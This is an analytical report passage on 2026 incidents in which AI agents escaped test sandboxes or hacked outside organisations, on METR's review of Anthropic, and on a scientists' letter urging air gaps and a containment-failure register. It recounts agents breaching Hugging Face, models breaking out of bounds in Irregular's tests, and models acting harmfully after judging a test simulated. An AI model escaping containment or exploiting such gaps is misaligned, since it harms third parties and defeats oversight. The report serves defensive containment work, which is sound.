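METR's investigation of Anthropic covers all four incidents in Irregular's test environments. Anthropic has agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

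An outside review is useful because Anthropic has already changed its own view. It now says its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude said. It has also studied the January incident in less depth than the other three, so METR may be the first to examine it thoroughly.

Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which lets other researchers dispute its reading of the model's behaviour. The transcript is less useful for finding out how the connection came to be open, because somebody made that mistake in Irregular's network before the model started acting. Anthropic's description of the agreement mentions its own transcripts and employees but not Irregular's machines or staff, so METR would probably need Irregular's cooperation to find out who set up the network and whether anyone tested it.

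METR could also check whether Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts missed anything, but reading a random sample would be a poor way to do it. Suppose the search missed 100 serious incidents among the roughly 472 million transcripts that its first scan did not flag. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, METR would need to read n transcripts, where

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 100/472,000,000) ≈ 14 million.

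It would do much better to find out which test environments shared the faulty network settings and then read every run from those environments.

### The scientists' open letter

On 13 October, AI and security researchers published an open letter calling for changes in how developers contain their models. Early reports counted more than 200 signatures, and the Greek news site Infocom later counted 499. The best-known signatories are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) also lists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest.

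The signatories start from the companies' own disclosures that AI models "bypassed insufficiently sandboxed environments" and compromised outside organisations. This account is well supported, although "bypassed" fits the OpenAI case better than Irregular's, where the connection was open, so the models had nothing to bypass.

The letter's signatories blame the developers for much of this. They call the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, and argue that better sandboxes and procedures could have prevented such breaches. Infobae and elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian la “negligencia” de los laboratorios de IA* both use "negligencia", a harsher word than "lapse". The criticism applies strongly to Irregular's tests, since a connection test lasting seconds could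 have exposed at least one of the open paths. It applies less clearly to OpenAI, because agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw that routine updates would not have fixed. But OpenAI staff had seen agents on the internet weeks earlier, and ordinary security practice would have been to stop and find out how they got there.

The signatories also assume that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a model's behaviour will cause a security failure. According to Infocom, they want developers to weigh this uncertainty when deciding what a connected model may do. Anthropic's experience supports this assumption. The company admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's, and that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The signatories conclude that developers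 need both better-behaved models and stronger containment. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* quotes them as asking for "more AI safety research and more emphasis on containment technologies and procedures".

They also predict that without immediate changes, future incidents will be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure". This is harder to establish from the 2026 cases, where the known damage was fairly limited. The near misses at AISI and the rapid improvement in models' hacking skills are better evidence than that damage.

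The signatories draw three recommendations from these premises, which dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes in full. Organisations should adopt high-assurance containment immediately and "initially default to air gapping cyber-capable models". An international body should standardise safe ways to give models more access than an air gap allows, and track containment failures. Companies should have to report security incidents involving these failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

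### Would an air gap have worked?

A physical air gap is a stronger measure than one that is only a setting. The letter in Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* defines the term as "disconnecting from the internet". dpa-AFX includes systems that are isolated "logically", meaning by software. A software air gap could fail as the settings at Irregular did, unless someone tested the connection or physically removed it.

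The table applies the letter's recommendations to the main cases.

| Case | Would an air gap have prevented it? | Would a register of containment failures include it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Yes, if it enclosed the package server as well as the sandboxes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent questions a chatbot | Yes, if it enclosed the DNS service | Probably, although there was no break-in |
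| Models break out of bounds in Irregular's tests | Yes, if someone confirmed that every machine was disconnected | Yes |
| Models target real people in AISI's test | Yes, but AISI had designed the test to use the internet | Unclear, because AISI had granted the connection |

A strict air gap would also be awkward for third-party evaluators, because something has to pass commands between the developer's model and the evaluator's sandbox. To remove that link, the developer would have to host the sandbox itself or give the evaluator a copy of the model's weights. Hosting the sandbox would make the evaluator less independent, and sharing the weights would give thieves another place to steal them from. Anthropic's rule of allowing only the connection to the model is probably the nearest practical substitute.

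The recommendation covers organisations that deploy models as well as those that test them. It is much easier to apply to a test than to a product, because a commercial model is of little use to most customers if it can't work with anything online. The word "initially" and the plan for safer kinds of access suggest that the signatories don't want a permanent ban.

OpenAI later decided to use network controls to cut its whole training cluster off from the live internet. This is less strict than an air gap, but it would have blocked more of the routes that agents used in 2026 than a rule covering only individual sandboxes. If Anthropic's prototypes show that an air gap would slow its staff only slightly, the case for applying the letter's default to testing becomes much stronger.

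### International standards and a register of failures

The signatories accept that some useful work requires a connection, so they want standards for allowing one safely. For example, a standard could limit a sandbox to a short list of sites, forbid requests that post anything, and require someone to attack the gateway before the test. Three US agencies recommended voluntary practices of this kind three days after the letter appeared.

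An international body would depend on governments that disagree about what they need. The Standard's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report, notes that the Trump administration had only just lifted a block on US companies giving AISI early access to their models. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days before the scientists' letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. That seems too optimistic about test environments, since the act's code of practice covers what evaluators may see of a model but includes little about what the model can reach. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed a separate proposal for a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts in September.

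A shared register may be easier to agree on. Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI institute and one of the signatories, compares it to the study of air accidents, which lets the whole industry learn from each accident. Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports that he thinks countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations. He also thinks developers could have prevented some of the breaches with basic measures, such as disconnecting the test environment and giving the systems fewer permissions.

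The events of July strongly support sharing reports, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that found the problem at Irregular. If OpenAI had been required to report the late-May sighting, its competitors could have started looking almost two months earlier.

For that to happen, the rules would have to count any unintended connection as a failure, even if no outsider suffered harm. They would also have to specify whether an attack over a permitted connection counts. Otherwise the register might omit the incident at AISI, though other evaluators can learn as much from it as from any of the escapes. Publishing "eventually" is sensible because early publication could help attackers if the flaw still exists elsewhere. A confidential report could go to other developers within days, and a public version could follow once the flaw is fixed.

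The letter has no legal force, and the U.S. administration opposes binding rules that it thinks would hinder innovation. The signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient, including the accord six companies signed with the White House in September. Until a government requires reporting, a developer that discloses a failure faces embarrassment and legal risk that a competitor can avoid by staying silent about its own.

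### Objections and partial defences

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to Reuters, he considers the incidents mainly engineering failures and not evidence of existential risk. His view conflicts with some of the alarm surrounding the letter, but much less with its recommendations, because the signatories also blame poor engineering and people can want a test network disconnected without believing that AI threatens humanity.

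Limits on what offline tests can measure are a more serious problem for the letter. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that security specialists were already debating in August whether to connect their sandboxes to the internet. Connecting them would reverse a generation of practice, in which companies isolated dangerous software to prevent damage elsewhere.

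Anthropic's simulations show why some evaluators want a live connection. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from this how they would behave if they knew a target was real. An air-gapped test has the same weakness whenever the model notices that it is offline. A live test would settle the question, but it would expose strangers to the model. The edited transcripts that Anthropic and AISI use are a much safer way to learn more. Evaluators can keep tests offline by default and still make exceptions for the few that need a live connection.

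Reuters' report on the letter includes no reply from the companies. Some security specialists have partly defended them. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, told Axios that the incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also quotes Robert Costello, chief digital and information officer at Merlin Group, who expects frontier AI companies to set the standard "for designing systems that assume human error". He thinks every company makes such mistakes, but that the stakes are higher for frontier AI companies.

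These comments concede that the companies made avoidable errors, and in doing so defend them against the charge that they have lost control of their models. Both men work for businesses that may benefit from the conclusion that better security would help, and Axios reports that start-ups have begun selling products to secure AI sandboxes. Their diagnosis should be read with some caution, but it matches what happened at Irregular. It is a less complete explanation of what happened at OpenAI, whose own red team was still finding previously unknown flaws more than two months after the breach.

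In response to Anthropic's first disclosure, Willison called tests of hacking ability "spectacularly risky" and urged every AI lab to watch its sandboxes closely. Such monitoring during the run would have limited the damage in most of the cases, even where earlier checks had failed.

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for reporting their incidents, but argues that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. He slightly overstates this on discovery, because Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. But Hugging Face could not tell whose model it was, and the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Holz is right that the public would know very little about these cases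 if the developers had kept quiet.

He praises the disclosure but not the checks. A developer can honestly report an incident after skipping a connection test, but outsiders still have to take its word that it now runs one.

### Records that outlast the test

SC Media's commentary, written for companies that buy tests from evaluators, treats the missing evidence as a contractual problem. Besides the dated record of each run, it proposes requiring evaluators that discover a serious defect to tell customers, on request, which of their earlier runs used the faulty configuration.

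It can be hard to establish later how a test environment was set up for a particular run. Logs expire, one team may run the test while another manages the machines, and somebody may change a setting without recording which runs used it. The commentary therefore recommends that evaluators record this information from the start, including whether customers shared infrastructure and where the evaluator stored the evidence.

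Anthropic could have used such a right on 27 July, when it told Irregular about the first three incidents, to get a complete list of runs on the affected networks. That list should have included the January run, which Anthropic did not find until August. It would also help settle whether the fault was in one scenario or several.

The commentary calls for the "effective network-access policy", but an evaluator in a hurry might copy this from the settings or the test plan. The record therefore has to contain the results of attempted connections.

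The commentary also describes what an evaluator should tell its customers after finding a serious defect. The notice would list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed and any outside network activity. It would also state which evidence the evaluator had examined and which was still missing. According to the commentary, this would probably help smaller customers most, because large AI companies can often get such answers through their existing relationships with evaluators.

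A contract of this kind protects the customer, but the company whose database a model has entered isn't a party to it. The developer and evaluator could add a promise to notify affected outsiders within a fixed time. They would also need to decide which of them will do it, since each might otherwise wait for the other.

### Grades and access

Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. He proposes scoring sandboxes on how well they contain an agent. A common scale would help buyers without a security team and give evaluators a reason to compete on isolation as well as speed. Companies that sell sandboxes also stand to gain from a scale on which their products score well, so somebody else should set the tests.

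A single score could badly mislead people. Suppose a sandbox scores 9 out of 10 for protecting its host machine, 9 for limiting the model's tools and 2 for network isolation. Its average of 6.7 looks respectable, but a model needs only one weakness to escape. Publishing the separate scores and basing the overall grade on the lowest would be better.

The score would also have to apply to a particular installation. AISI's sandboxing software can run offline or with open internet access, depending on a few lines of configuration, so a score for the software alone would be of little use in judging a particular test. A score based on one model's attacks could also be too high once a stronger model is available. A useful score would therefore include the software version, the settings, the date and the model that attacked the sandbox.

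Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could check some of this themselves. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the nonprofit think tank Brookings, discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that leading AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. The title's distinction between access and evidence also applies to test environments. Outsiders will learn about isolation from the access METR's employees have at Anthropic only if those employees examine isolation and publish what they find.

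An embedded evaluator could choose a test without warning, try to reach an outside server from the machines the model might control, and keep the results. Doing this before the developer switches off the model's filters would give the developer time to fix an open connection. The evaluator should report how many environments were tested and how many failed, because readers can't tell either number from a statement that the checks were "satisfactory". For tests like Irregular's, the developer's contract would also have to give the evaluator access to the third party's network.
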